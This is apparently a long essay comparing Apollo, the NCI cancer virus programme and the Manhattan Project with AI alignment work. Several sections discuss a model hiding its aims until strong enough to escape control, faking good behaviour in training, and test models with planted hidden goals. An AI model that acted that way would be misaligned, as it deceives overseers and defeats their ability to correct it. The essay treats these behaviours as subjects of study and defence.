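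The 20-month halt applied only to crewed flight. The first Saturn V flew a little over nine months after the fire. NASA could redesign the cabin and test the rocket at the same time because an uncrewed flight did not need the new cabin. The Soviets also paused, flying no cosmonauts for 18 months after Vladimir Komarov died in the crash of Soyuz 1 in April 1967. Nearly two years passed between the second and third flights of their N1 rocket. The N1 failed again despite that pause, and the Soviets still had not fired its first stage on the ground.

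The essay is right that NASA stopped putting people at risk until it had dealt with the causes of the fire, and that its managers would not launch with a known failure unexplained. It also gives a good example of a deadline interfering with a test. Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that, under time pressure, it had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model. The essay proposes giving outside evaluators at least 60 working days with a new frontier model, compared with the 20 recommended in a European code of practice. Apollo offers some support for a fixed period, since nobody could speed up a test by declaring the rocket ready. But a longer period helps only if the tests can reveal the fault, and repeating a test that the model recognises may make everyone more confident without revealing it.

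### Failures that leave no second attempt

NASA could recover from the failure of Apollo 6 because nobody was on board, instruments showed what had gone wrong, and there were more rockets. An AI developer is often in a similar position. If a new customer-service system starts promising refunds that the company does not offer, people notice, the company pays for some of them, and engineers retrain the model. It makes sense to test a system like that as a whole in realistic use, because many faults appear only when all the parts work together.

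The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that trial and error stops working when it matters most. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets out the argument. Scientists usually reach the truth by being wrong first. Scholars believed for centuries that the Sun went round the Earth, and changed their minds after Galileo saw through his telescope that moons orbited Jupiter. With superintelligence, MIRI argues, the observation that disproved a theory of alignment would be a hostile system taking over the planet, and no one would be left to write a better theory.

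MIRI concludes that the danger comes from mistakes being lethal as well as from time being short. It argues that people would probably solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but would very likely settle on a wrong answer if they had three hundred years and no retries. If MIRI is right, neither an Apollo-sized budget nor a later deadline would be enough.

The argument depends on how much people can learn before the first attempt at which failure would be fatal. Apollo 11 also included a first attempt, since nobody had landed on the Moon or taken off from it, but NASA had made that attempt as small as it could. By July 1969 the crew and equipment had done almost everything else, so the astronauts could concentrate on the descent, the surface work and the ascent. Alignment researchers might likewise work up through increasingly capable models, learning from each one's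 failures, until the last step differs little from the one before.

MIRI's supporters would answer that the last step is different in kind. A lunar module cannot deliberately behave well in Earth orbit to conceal what it will do later, but a model that wanted to escape its developers' control would have good reason to cooperate while it was too weak to succeed. Its earlier record might therefore be poor evidence of what it would do once it was strong enough. The strength of this reply depends on whether such a model could hide its aims from people looking for them, which researchers can partly investigate now.

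### Practising on models built to fail

Researchers can investigate a bad tendency, such as pursuing a hidden goal, by deliberately training a model to have it and then seeing whether their methods can find and remove it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the mice and flies that biologists study. Because they put the fault there themselves, they can tell when a method has missed it.

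Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who led the experiment with the trigger described earlier, explains why this matters in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025. He wrote that most current models were pretty well aligned, and that the failures researchers had found so far were the easy kind. Misaligned models stated bad intentions in their reasoning or revealed their misalignment in invented scenarios. He expected later models to hide it better, and was most worried about training them on long real-world tasks, such as running a business. Those tasks reward gaining money and influence, and a model that has learned to pursue them for their own sake has a reason to fake good behaviour during training.

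Hubinger's colleague Chris Olah has a scale for how hard alignment might be, running from the steam engine through Apollo to P versus NP, a famous unsolved problem in computer science. If alignment only requires training away visible bad behaviour, it is a steam-engine problem, which engineers can solve by trying things and fixing what breaks. Hubinger thinks the evidence has not ruled out something as hard as Apollo. But the situation he describes is worse than Apollo's in one way. At present, people review what a model does, correct the training and try again. Once they can no longer understand its work well enough, or it becomes good at faking, they will have to do what he calls "one-shotting alignment", which means designing a training process that they trust to produce an aligned model even though they cannot reliably check whether it has.

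He suspects that the strongest evidence for such a process will come from testing it beforehand on model organisms, which would serve an alignment programme as Huntsville's simulators served the Saturn V. But a simulator is useful only to the extent that it resembles flight, and NASA could measure a real launch and correct its simulators. Alignment researchers cannot yet compare a fault they planted in a weak model with one that arises by itself in a system more capable than they are. They can at least compare planted faults with those that developers find in ordinary models, and each close match would be some reason to trust the method.

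Hubinger also hopes to replace the missing checks by looking inside models. A more capable model can probably pretend to behave well in a test more convincingly, but it is less clear that it can avoid thinking about the pretence. If researchers could read those thoughts directly from the model's internal numbers, they would have something like the instruments on Apollo 6, which recorded faults that nobody on the ground could see. This would weaken MIRI's argument more than any number of well-behaved models, because researchers could discover a dangerous tendency before the model acted on it.

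### OpenAI's four-year deadline

In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a new team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to work on the rest of the problem. The team would test its methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether it could detect them.

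A footnote defined success as convincing other machine learning and safety researchers, through evidence and arguments, that the problem was solved. This was more definite than most statements of the goal, but it made success depend on the judgement of researchers who disagree about what alignment is.

Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, worked backwards from the deadline in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. To finish by mid-2027, he wanted the automated researcher mostly done by mid-2026. By mid-2025 the team would need to know which methods could make it trustworthy, so that most of the remaining work was engineering. That left roughly two years for the research. Fleming's planners had done much the same for Apollo, but they knew what most of their tasks were, while Leike was setting deadlines for discoveries.

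The team did not last long enough to test the schedule. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, after ten months, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining staff of about 25 to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received anything close to the promised share. Managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, which might have meant 5 per cent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Its leaders said publicly at the time that they wanted to emphasise testing the models they were developing over theories about making future ones safe.

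More safety researchers left over the following months, including Collin Burns (Fortune, 2024), who had worked on training strong models with weaker ones. OpenAI set up a "mission alignment" team that September to promote the company's mission, not to continue the technical programme. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven members elsewhere in early 2026.

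Superalignment is therefore weak evidence on whether a crash programme can align AI, because OpenAI never funded one. It does show that a public deadline achieves little when the people who have to meet it do not control their resources. Kennedy's date came with a budget from Congress and an administrator who defended it, whereas Leike had to ask for chips every quarter, in competition with colleagues building products.

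OpenAI kept setting dates, but for a different goal. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had met its target of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says such a system could also do alignment research, so part of Leike's plan survives. However, OpenAI's deadline is for building a system that can do research, whereas Leike's was for having solved the alignment problem.

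### Who sets the date for alignment

Kennedy chose the deadline for the Moon landing, and if NASA had missed it, the country would have been embarrassed and might have landed a crew in 1971. Alignment researchers can set a date too, but the deadline that matters is the day somebody builds a system that existing methods cannot control. Nobody knows when that will be, and the people making AI more capable influence it most.

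Leike said as much to Filan in 2023. If progress in AI slowed down, his project might take longer, "but for the best reasons", since the problem would also be less urgent. If progress sped up, the team would have to change its plans. He also worried about what would happen near the end. Suppose a company has a model that is probably safe and could earn a billion dollars a week, but a few experts still have doubts. The company waits a week, and then another. The experts' tests are inconclusive and they ask for more time, while the cost of waiting keeps rising. Leike proposed getting much better at measuring how aligned a model is. Apollo 8 shows why that matters, since NASA could satisfy itself about the rocket because the engineers could test their repairs.

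An alignment programme could also try to delay its deadline by slowing AI development. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in September 2026 that no company should keep scaling up at maximum speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that one company could not solve the problem alone.

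Anthropic went further that November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

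The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic delayed one training run but not its research, so its staff could keep finding better methods and use them when training began.

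The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

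These figures depend on the waiting periods applying throughout the period of rapid progress, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. They also measure only the delay to capabilities. Six weeks might still help alignment a great deal if researchers used them to find a fault in the training process before the run began, just as a few weeks on the ground could save a Saturn V. Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, according to a comment under StanislavKrym's post.

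The two sides disagree most about how much time alignment needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei writes that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He does say that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the United States' lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.

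They also disagree about what should hold a company back. One option is to block a model that reaches a certain level of capability until its developer has made matching improvements in safety. This resembles Apollo's practice of explaining each failure before the next launch, and it means the programme doesn't have to guess a date. But somebody has to judge whether the improvements are good enough, and Lifland expects those judgements to be contested while the science of risk assessment is so immature. His group would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, because an inspector could enforce that limit without deciding how aligned a model is.

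## Planning discoveries in advance: the search for cancer viruses

Jan Leike's schedule for OpenAI's Superalignment team set dates for discoveries that nobody had yet made. In the 1960s the US National Cancer Institute (NCI) tried to plan discoveries on a much larger scale. It used methods from the military and the space programme to look for viruses that cause cancer in people, and hoped to develop a vaccine. The search, best known as the Special Virus Cancer Program, ran from 1964 to 1978. It is probably the closest historical test of Apollo-style planning on an unsolved scientific problem. It was an easier test than alignment would be in one way, because doctors already agreed on what a vaccine should do and how to run a trial of one.

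### Why the institute wanted a plan

Peyton Rous showed in 1911 that a virus could give chickens cancer, but few cancer researchers took much interest until 1953, when others confirmed that Ludwik Gross had caused leukaemia in mice with an extract containing a virus. If viruses caused leukaemia in mice, they might also cause it in children, and a vaccine might prevent it. *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, by Carl Baker, describes the excitement that followed. Baker helped design the virus programme and later directed NCI.

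NCI paid for most of its research through grants. A scientist proposed a project, a panel of specialists scored it, and the institute funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. Kenneth Endicott, who became director in 1960, thought this suited individual projects but not problems that needed virologists, doctors, animal breeders and manufacturers to work together. He preferred contracts for those problems. Under a contract, the government specifies the work, and one contractor can supply what another needs. In May 1962 Louis Carrese, who had worked on defence contracts, joined Baker in looking for a way to plan cancer research as a whole.

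Some of the scientists had doubts from the start. In October 1962 NCI held the first meeting of its Human Cancer Virus Task Force, a group of researchers from several laboratories. One of them, Frank Horsfall of the Sloan-Kettering Institute, warned that it might be a mistake to suggest there was a satisfactory systematic way of discovering the unknown. He thought science had advanced through individual effort and wanted more of it. Ray Bryan, the chairman, replied that NCI could make individuals more productive by taking over routine work, such as screening specimens and observing animals.

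### How the Convergence Technique worked

Baker and Carrese called their method the Convergence Technique. In *The Convergence Technique*, Carrese and Baker (1967) explain that they could not simply copy engineers' charts, which need a time for every task, because nobody can say how long it will take to find a virus that may not exist. They kept the chart but left out precise completion dates for each project. They ordered the steps by "research logic", meaning that each step depended on what earlier ones had established. A matrix then matched the steps to the people, materials, equipment, buildings and money they would need.

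Baker and Carrese tried their ideas on NCI's search for cancer drugs as well as its virus work. In drug development, every chemical goes through much the same series of tests before it reaches patients, so planners know the steps even if they cannot tell which chemical will pass. In the virus work, planners had to guess the steps too. They assumed that a human cancer virus would behave like those researchers had already found in mice and chickens.

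Bryan's plan of February 1963, which he wrote while the technique was still being developed, shows how the goal of determining whether viruses cause human cancers led to contracts. For leukaemia, Bryan divided the work into four problems: detecting a candidate virus, growing it in the laboratory, proving that it could cause tumours, and showing that it caused the disease in people. Under the first two, he listed methods that had worked in animals and marked those for which NCI was considering contracts. One way to detect a virus was with an electron microscope, so two cancer laboratories, in Buffalo and Houston, proposed to run microscope centres for the task force.

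Managers could also use the order of the problems to decide when to wait. For leukaemia, Bryan wrote, there would be no basis for starting on the third and fourth problems until somebody had solved the first two. He added that if a substantial effort found nothing after a few years, that would not prove that leukaemia had no viral cause, but NCI would have to reconsider its reliance on the animal examples. This was more foresight than the sponsors of the nuclear aircraft had shown at a similar stage.

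Besides borrowing charts, NCI wanted the kind of legal powers to award contracts that NASA and the Defense Department had, and a large contractor-run laboratory like theirs. An article on Bunk, a history website, traces NCI's planning methods to the RAND Corporation, which had devised them for the military. But NCI's planners had to guess where one biological problem ended and the next began, whereas Apollo's engineers had designed the boundaries that divided up their work.

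### From a child's blood to a vaccine

By the summer of 1964, the first step in the leukaemia plan looked promising. Two NCI researchers, Dalton and Moloney, had examined blood plasma from more than 50 children with acute leukaemia. In eight cases they saw particles that resembled the mouse leukaemia virus. They saw none in plasma from 86 healthy people, 36 of whom were young children.

Another result came from work on Burkitt's lymphoma, a cancer first described in Africa. A researcher named Epstein had injected cells from one patient into four young monkeys. Three survived for two years, and two of those had bone marrow full of cells that looked just like those of the original tumour. In July Endicott sent these findings to the head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NCI's parent agency. He wrote that a deliberate programme would quite probably settle several critical questions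 about whether viruses caused leukaemia, and asked for an extra $10 million. He also mentioned that Epstein had since found similar bone-marrow damage in uninjected monkeys. Congress provided the money, and NCI started what it first called the Special Virus Leukemia Program.

The second step was to grow a virus, which can take months. The drug company Pfizer, under an NCI contract, had added mouse leukaemia virus to a culture of mouse cells. The cells produced no visible virus for several months, then a few particles, then large quantities. Pfizer set up a similar culture of human tissue, and other contractors injected material from human tumours into monkeys and apes. If a human virus had appeared and caused tumours, the next steps in the plan would have been to link it to the disease in patients and then develop a vaccine.

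The programme stalled at the step of growing a virus. In July 1971 scientists at the M. D. Anderson Institute in Houston, which had received about $2.7 million from the programme, announced that they had isolated a probable human cancer virus. Other laboratories in the programme soon concluded that it was a mouse virus that had contaminated the culture, though later tests made this less certain. That December a team at the University of Southern California announced a virus from human cancer cells it had grown in cats, but its rivals said it was a cat virus. Scientists at Georgetown University, also under contract, reacted directly to the California announcement by announcing a third candidate at the same time.

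Wade (1971), in *Special Virus Cancer Program*, an investigation for the journal Science, suggested that closer coordination could at least have produced minimum criteria for announcing a human cancer virus. By then the programme had a master plan that took cancer vaccines through five phases and three subphases, with many boxes carrying labels such as "decision point". Such decision points are of little use if laboratories cannot agree on whether they have reached them.

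### What the programme found instead

The programme's budget rose from $10 million in 1964 to $36 million in fiscal year 1971 and $49 million the year after. The Bunk article gives a total of more than $6 billion, but that figure must be in much later dollars, since 14 years at $49 million is less than $700 million.

The programme did not find the virus it was looking for, but its contractors largely ruled out 31 adenoviruses as causes of human cancer. Some of these did cause tumours in animals. *Steve Oroszlan*, a memoir by one of the scientists involved, recalls that the survey of cancer patients was negative and that the group then had to move quickly to another kind of virus. Such a negative result is useful because it saves other people from looking in the same place.

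The planners were also partly right that viruses cause human cancer. *Are There More Human Cancer Viruses Left to Be Found?* lists seven viruses now known to cause tumours in people. One of them, the Epstein-Barr virus, had helped to inspire the programme because it was associated with Burkitt's lymphoma. According to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*, researchers identified HTLV-1, which causes a rare adult leukaemia, in 1980 and found two types of papillomavirus in cervical cancers in 1983. Vaccines now protect people against papillomavirus and hepatitis B, another virus on the list. About one cancer case in six has a viral origin, according to Medical Xpress (2019), but no single virus causes them all.

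The most important discovery from this research was that cells contain oncogenes, genes that can make a cell cancerous when activated. In 1969 Robert Huebner and George Todaro, two of the programme's leaders, proposed that every cell inherits such genes from ancient viruses and that radiation, chemicals or ageing can switch them on. They were right that cells contain these genes, but the genes did not come from viruses.

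*How Tumor Virology Evolved into Cancer Biology and Transformed Oncology* (Varmus, 2016) describes how a small group at the University of California, San Francisco, found the answer in the mid-1970s. The Rous virus carries a gene called src that makes cells cancerous. The virologist Peter Vogt had a mutant that lacked src but could still multiply. The group made radioactive DNA copies of the full virus and removed every piece that matched the mutant, which left a probe for src alone. The probe stuck to DNA from healthy, uninfected chickens, and later to DNA from other birds and from mammals. So src was a normal animal gene that the virus had picked up. The result shifted attention from infection to damage in a cell's own genes.

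### A Moon landing for cancer

While the virus programme's scientists were announcing rival viruses, Congress was debating a much bigger effort. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist and lobbyist, believed that researchers already knew enough to attack cancer and that NCI was too slow in turning their results into treatments. She and the cancer specialist Sidney Farber proposed a panel of consultants, which in November 1970 recommended a new independent agency, a comprehensive plan and more money. *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the campaign, examines how this obscure panel's ideas reached President Nixon's State of the Union message only weeks later. The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed on 23 December 1971, gave NCI more money and authority instead of creating a new agency.

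Supporters compared the campaign to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. In the President's Cancer Panel's *Genesis and Evolution of the National Cancer Program* (1999), the policy analyst Michael McGeary recalls that many scientists rejected the comparison. They saw Apollo and the atomic bomb as essentially engineering problems that required applying existing knowledge, while the critical knowledge about cancer was missing. The physician Lewis Thomas argued in his essay *The Planning of Science* that applied work requires a high degree of certainty at the outset, whereas an important question in basic research starts from uncertainty, so nobody can schedule the answer.

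NCI went ahead with a national plan anyway and gave a firm of systems analysts an $800,000 contract to develop it. Harry Eagle, a specialist in growing cells, had told NCI's advisers in 1962 that a group was unlikely to do better than the same number of people working separately. He said much the same in 1971, when NCI gathered leading scientists to discuss the new plans. By 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria were complaining on national television that the cancer programme was taking money from basic research. NCI's advisory board at least partly agreed, according to The Cancer Letter, a newsletter that covered the institute.

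The objection that nobody knew enough to plan did not apply to smoking. Its link with cancer was already known, though many people ignored or denied it. In November 1973 the advisory board passed a resolution naming smoking as a main cause of the rise in lung cancer. The White House lost or overlooked the resolution, according to a short item printed alongside The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* (1974). A crash programme against smoking would have had a clear target and fairly well-understood methods.

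### The case against the virus programme

Wade interviewed virologists who thought the programme's management was as bad as its planning. Huebner, Todaro and a third branch chief, Robert Manaker, each controlled at least as much money as the $6 million that NIH's main virology panel awarded in a year. Outside scientists sat on the groups that reviewed contracts, but often saw the papers only on the morning of the meeting. In at least one group, members could approve a contract without comment but had to justify a vote against it in writing, and abstentions counted as approval. Of the nine members of Huebner's own group, six held contracts from the programme and two worked for NCI.

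Almost all the critics who spoke to Wade asked him not to name them, many because they feared losing funds. Academic scientists also had a reason to prefer grants, which let them choose their own projects. One of them said that grants could have achieved the same results for between a sixth and a tenth of the cost, but there was no calculation to check.

The criticisms gained weight when an official committee repeated several of them. In 1973 NCI's advisory board asked Norton Zinder, a molecular biologist, to lead a nine-member review. His committee met contractors, staff and reviewers over the following year. It reported that the people who judged contracts generally held generous ones themselves, and that until June 1973 they often sat on the committee reviewing their own. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, which the committee thought partly explained why some of the research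 was poor. It also found that the programme's targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its budget grew, so that the programme seemed to have become an end in itself.

The committee thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it did not object to the search for them or to the amount of money. But the programme had spent $42 million on 131 contracts in a single year, compared with $7 million for NCI's other virology grants, and supported only a small fraction of the relevant scientists. The committee recommended ending all existing contracts over three years, opening the competition to everyone and giving outsiders a majority on the review groups.

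The report recommended keeping the programme's shared supplies, however. It said NCI should go on providing standard viruses, cells, animals and reagents (the antibodies and other substances that laboratories use in tests), and should offer them to any scientist on merit. According to the report, some highly qualified people had been unable to get certain reagents because they did not take part in the programme.

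### The defence

In its formal reply, reproduced by the Cancer History Project, NCI denied that it had ever expected a quick solution. It said the contracts added to ordinary research instead of replacing it, and that they supported 2,290 people, of whom about 600 were professionals, 230 were trainees and the rest were technical staff. These people had published 1,183 papers in fiscal year 1972. Fourteen reviewers voted on each proposal by secret ballot, and NCI promised new review panels with a majority of members from outside NIH. NCI also made the fair legal point that it could not simply hand control of a contract to outside scientists, because a contract buys something that the government has specified.

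These figures show that the programme was large and busy, but not that it chose its projects well. Baker defends the programme more for what it supplied. In the early 1960s, laboratories grew their own cells, with little coordination, and often mislabelled them. When a contractor tested 102 cultures from 16 laboratories, a quarter were contaminated, and two-thirds of the laboratories had sent at least one bad sample. A contaminated culture can mislead a researcher for years, since a virus found in it may have come from the wrong animal. NCI set up certified cell banks, tested its suppliers and had companies make large quantities of antibodies to known viruses.

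Many virologists doubted that companies could make good enough reagents. Baker answered that scientists could check the reagents with the same tests they used on their own and reject any that failed. The programme later supplied large amounts of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that makes DNA copies of genes stored as RNA, as they are in some viruses. Researchers used it to make probes for individual genes, including src. Contractors also built special laboratories for dangerous viruses and created the biohazard symbol that laboratories still use.

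Baker quotes scientists who thought the programme had been worthwhile. In 1982 James Watson, who shared a Nobel prize for the structure of DNA, called its reputation for failure an "unfair public misconception", because many of the cancer genes found in animal viruses seemed to have human counterparts. Anthony Fauci, who led NIH's infectious-disease institute, said in 1999 that much of what researchers knew about AIDS had come from earlier work on viral genes, cellular genes and cancer. HIV belongs to the same broad family as the mouse leukaemia viruses, so scientists who had studied that family for years had methods ready when AIDS appeared.

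### Whether planning helped, or only money

People who praised the programme's results did not necessarily credit its planning. Fauci credited "a lot of creative people", and Stephen O'Brien, an NCI geneticist whom Baker also quotes, credited an "infusion of money". No similar programme spent the same sum without central planning, so we can't directly compare results with and without it. The timing and source of each gain are better evidence of whether the planning helped.

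Planning does seem to have helped with the supply of research materials. Under the grant system, each laboratory made small batches of virus for itself, had little left after testing them, and would have gained nothing by making enough for everyone. NCI's managers arranged to mass-produce viruses before many researchers had asked for them, a decision that even Wade, in a critical article, called far-sighted. One viral protein cost about $1 million a gram, and scientists generally agreed that a grant panel would have been unlikely to pay for it.

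But this work began before the Convergence Technique. By September 1962 NCI already had three tissue banks, a distribution system and antibodies against six mouse viruses. The contamination results arrived in March 1963, and Baker dates the technique's first concrete form to about September 1963. Ordinary purchasing and quality control therefore began to produce benefits before anyone had drawn up a sequence of steps towards a vaccine.

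Planning has a weaker record on discoveries. Howard Temin and David Baltimore found reverse transcriptase in 1970 without money from the programme, though it had supplied Baltimore with virus. Officials then spent $4.5 million on virus for people studying the enzyme, and said they had quickly done work that would have taken ten years under grants. A prominent scientist in the field told Wade that this generosity was why so much "terrible work" had appeared. Both claims may have been right, since cheap supplies let good and bad laboratories work faster.

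Varmus went to San Francisco because he liked the team and its molecular methods. He was not convinced that most human cancers were infectious. His group met weekly and swapped ideas with other West Coast laboratories every few months, but did not follow a plan for finding oncogenes. He thinks the group may have found the src gene in normal cells as much as 25 years before genome sequencing would have revealed it. Vogt (2026), in *Cancer Genes*, attributes the discovery of oncogenes in part to a "tool chest" that researchers had built from bird viruses. The group needed Vogt's mutant and a supply of enzyme, but it came up with the idea of using them this way.

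Scheffler and Aviles (2022) give the planners more credit. In *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, they argue that the programme directly contributed to replacing its own theory, because its attempts to overcome the limits of virus research led to the idea of cellular oncogenes. This fits the careers of Huebner and Todaro, who began by looking for infectious viruses and later proposed inherited genes. However, they could change direction because they controlled large sums and could spend them on a new idea, not because the programme's charts provided for it. Wade found that active scientists in the programme regarded the charts as a harmless absurdity. Huebner's freedom over spending also let him steer contracts towards his own theory, which was one of the critics' complaints.

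### Tools and discoveries in alignment research

An alignment programme could plan its tools much as NCI planned its supplies. Researchers need test models with planted faults, datasets of good and bad behaviour, standard evaluations, and computing power. The programme can specify most of these in advance, order them from a supplier, and reject them if they don't meet the specification.

Suppose a programme orders 40 language models, half of which have a hidden goal, such as recommending one company's products whenever the user seems unlikely to notice. The contract could require each model with a hidden goal to pursue it in certain conditions and to look normal in a set of ordinary tests. An independent laboratory would check this before accepting the models, then keep secret which ones had hidden goals. Any research group could try its detection method on all 40 and compare scores with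 other groups. The programme could set a date and a budget for this work, because finishing it would not require any new discovery about alignment.

A crash programme for alignment could not plan in the same way for a method that finds every hidden goal in a model more capable than its testers. Managers could pay people to look for such a method and list what they would need to establish first, as Bryan did for leukaemia. But they would be guessing when the result would come, and perhaps which steps would lead to it. Bryan's plan depended on human leukaemia resembling leukaemia in mice, and an alignment plan might depend on naturally occurring faults resembling those that researchers plant. If the natural faults differed, researchers could complete every early step and still be no closer to a working method.

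Evaluations fall between tools and discoveries. A programme can order a test of whether a model will copy itself to another computer when told to. A test of whether a model is hiding its intentions is much harder to order, because nobody yet knows what would reliably reveal them. Similarly, NCI's microscopists could count virus-like particles but could not tell from a picture whether the particles caused leukaemia.

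The cancer programme also shows how shared tools can go wrong. One contaminated cell line can spoil experiments in dozens of laboratories, and a flawed set of test models could do the same. If all 20 faulty models had learned their hidden goals from documents in the same style, a method might detect only traces of that style, and every group using the set would overrate the method. So a programme should pay for more than one set and for people to check them for defects. It should also give outsiders access, as the Zinder committee recommended. Some test models might be too dangerous to publish, but the programme could still let qualified researchers, including those who thought its approach was mistaken, use them on secure computers.

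On this evidence, central planning is much better suited to building tools for alignment research than to making discoveries in it. But this is only one programme, and its planners may have been unlucky as well as wrong, since researchers found HTLV-1 just two years after it ended. Cancer researchers also had time to wait for a good idea to come from San Francisco. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may reasonably want to push for discoveries even if they cannot schedule them.

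## Running several approaches in parallel: the Manhattan Project

The cancer programme's planners guessed at one sequence of steps and got stuck near the beginning. The Manhattan Project's leaders also did not know which method would work, but they funded several at once. Nobody disputed what they were trying to make, so the project shows how a crash programme can deal with uncertainty about methods when its goal is clear.

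An atomic bomb depends on a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and more neutrons that split other nuclei. Early in 1942 physicists knew of two suitable materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, because its atoms weigh almost the same. Plutonium forms inside a nuclear reactor, but nobody had yet built a working reactor or made enough plutonium to see.

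### Betting on every horse

In May 1942 James Conant, the project's chief scientific adviser, had to recommend which methods the government should pay for. Three of them separated uranium-235. Gaseous diffusion pushes uranium gas through a porous barrier, which the lighter atoms cross slightly faster. Electromagnetic separation bends a beam of uranium atoms with magnets, and the lighter ones curve more sharply. A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms move outwards. The fourth method was to build reactors and make plutonium. A review that month found that no method was clearly ahead, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*. Conant warned that anyone who discarded some of the methods "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

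Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* gives two reasons why Conant backed all four approaches. He thought Germany might be up to a year ahead and that a three-month delay could be fatal. He also feared that if he turned anyone down, disappointed scientists would complain publicly. President Roosevelt approved the plan in June and asked only whether there was enough money.

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer, took charge in September. In October he asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they said within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests, but he started on the factories anyway.

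The project dropped the centrifuge that November. Its parts kept failing from vibration during trial runs, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history. The other three methods went straight to full-scale plants without a pilot stage, even though the gaseous diffusion team had not yet produced any uranium-235. But the centrifuge had been one of the two most promising methods a year earlier, and it later became the preferred method of poorer countries, as *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) points out. The failure of those particular machines did not show that every centrifuge would fail.

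### A good gun and the wrong plutonium

Robert Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, worked on two main designs for the bomb. The gun design fired one piece of material into another to form a mass large enough for a chain reaction. The implosion design surrounded a core with explosives that would squeeze it. The gun design drew on ordinary artillery and had priority, while a small group worked on implosion as a backup.

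A plutonium gun had to bring two pieces of plutonium together very fast. Some plutonium atoms split without being hit, and the neutrons they release could start the reaction before the pieces had properly met, making the bomb fizzle. Engineers aimed for 3,000 feet per second, and their gun turned out well. By early July 1944, it permanently changed shape only when the pressure inside reached 90,000 pounds per square inch, according to Hawkins (1961), in *Manhattan District History*.

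By then the gun design had proved unworkable for plutonium. Physicists had first measured how often plutonium splits by itself using tiny samples from a cyclotron, which makes new elements by firing particles at a target. The first samples from a reactor arrived in April and split at a rate five times higher. Plutonium that stays in a reactor can absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240, which splits by itself far more often. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that this might happen. The Department of Energy dates the decision to stop work on the plutonium gun to 17 July.

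Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within weeks. He created one division to study the physics of implosion and another to develop the explosives, and staffed them largely from existing groups. Implosion still looked unlikely to work, but the backup group had worked on it for more than a year. The mathematician John von Neumann had suggested in late 1943 that a faster, more even squeeze would need less plutonium. Oppenheimer told Groves that if the new measurements proved wrong within a month, the laboratory could return to the gun design and lose no more than a month.

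The hardest requirement was that the core collapse evenly from all sides. Los Alamos tested this in several ways in parallel, as it had pursued several designs. Hawkins lists five methods it used to study implosions, including X-rays, and researchers could compare the results. On 16 July 1945, the laboratory exploded an implosion bomb in the desert with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

### More than a race

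The uranium plants were also in trouble in 1944, because neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic separation was enriching the uranium enough. In June Oppenheimer suggested thermal diffusion, a method the project had rejected at the start. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but the other plants could use its output as their raw material. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental equipment. By April 1945 managers had settled on passing uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

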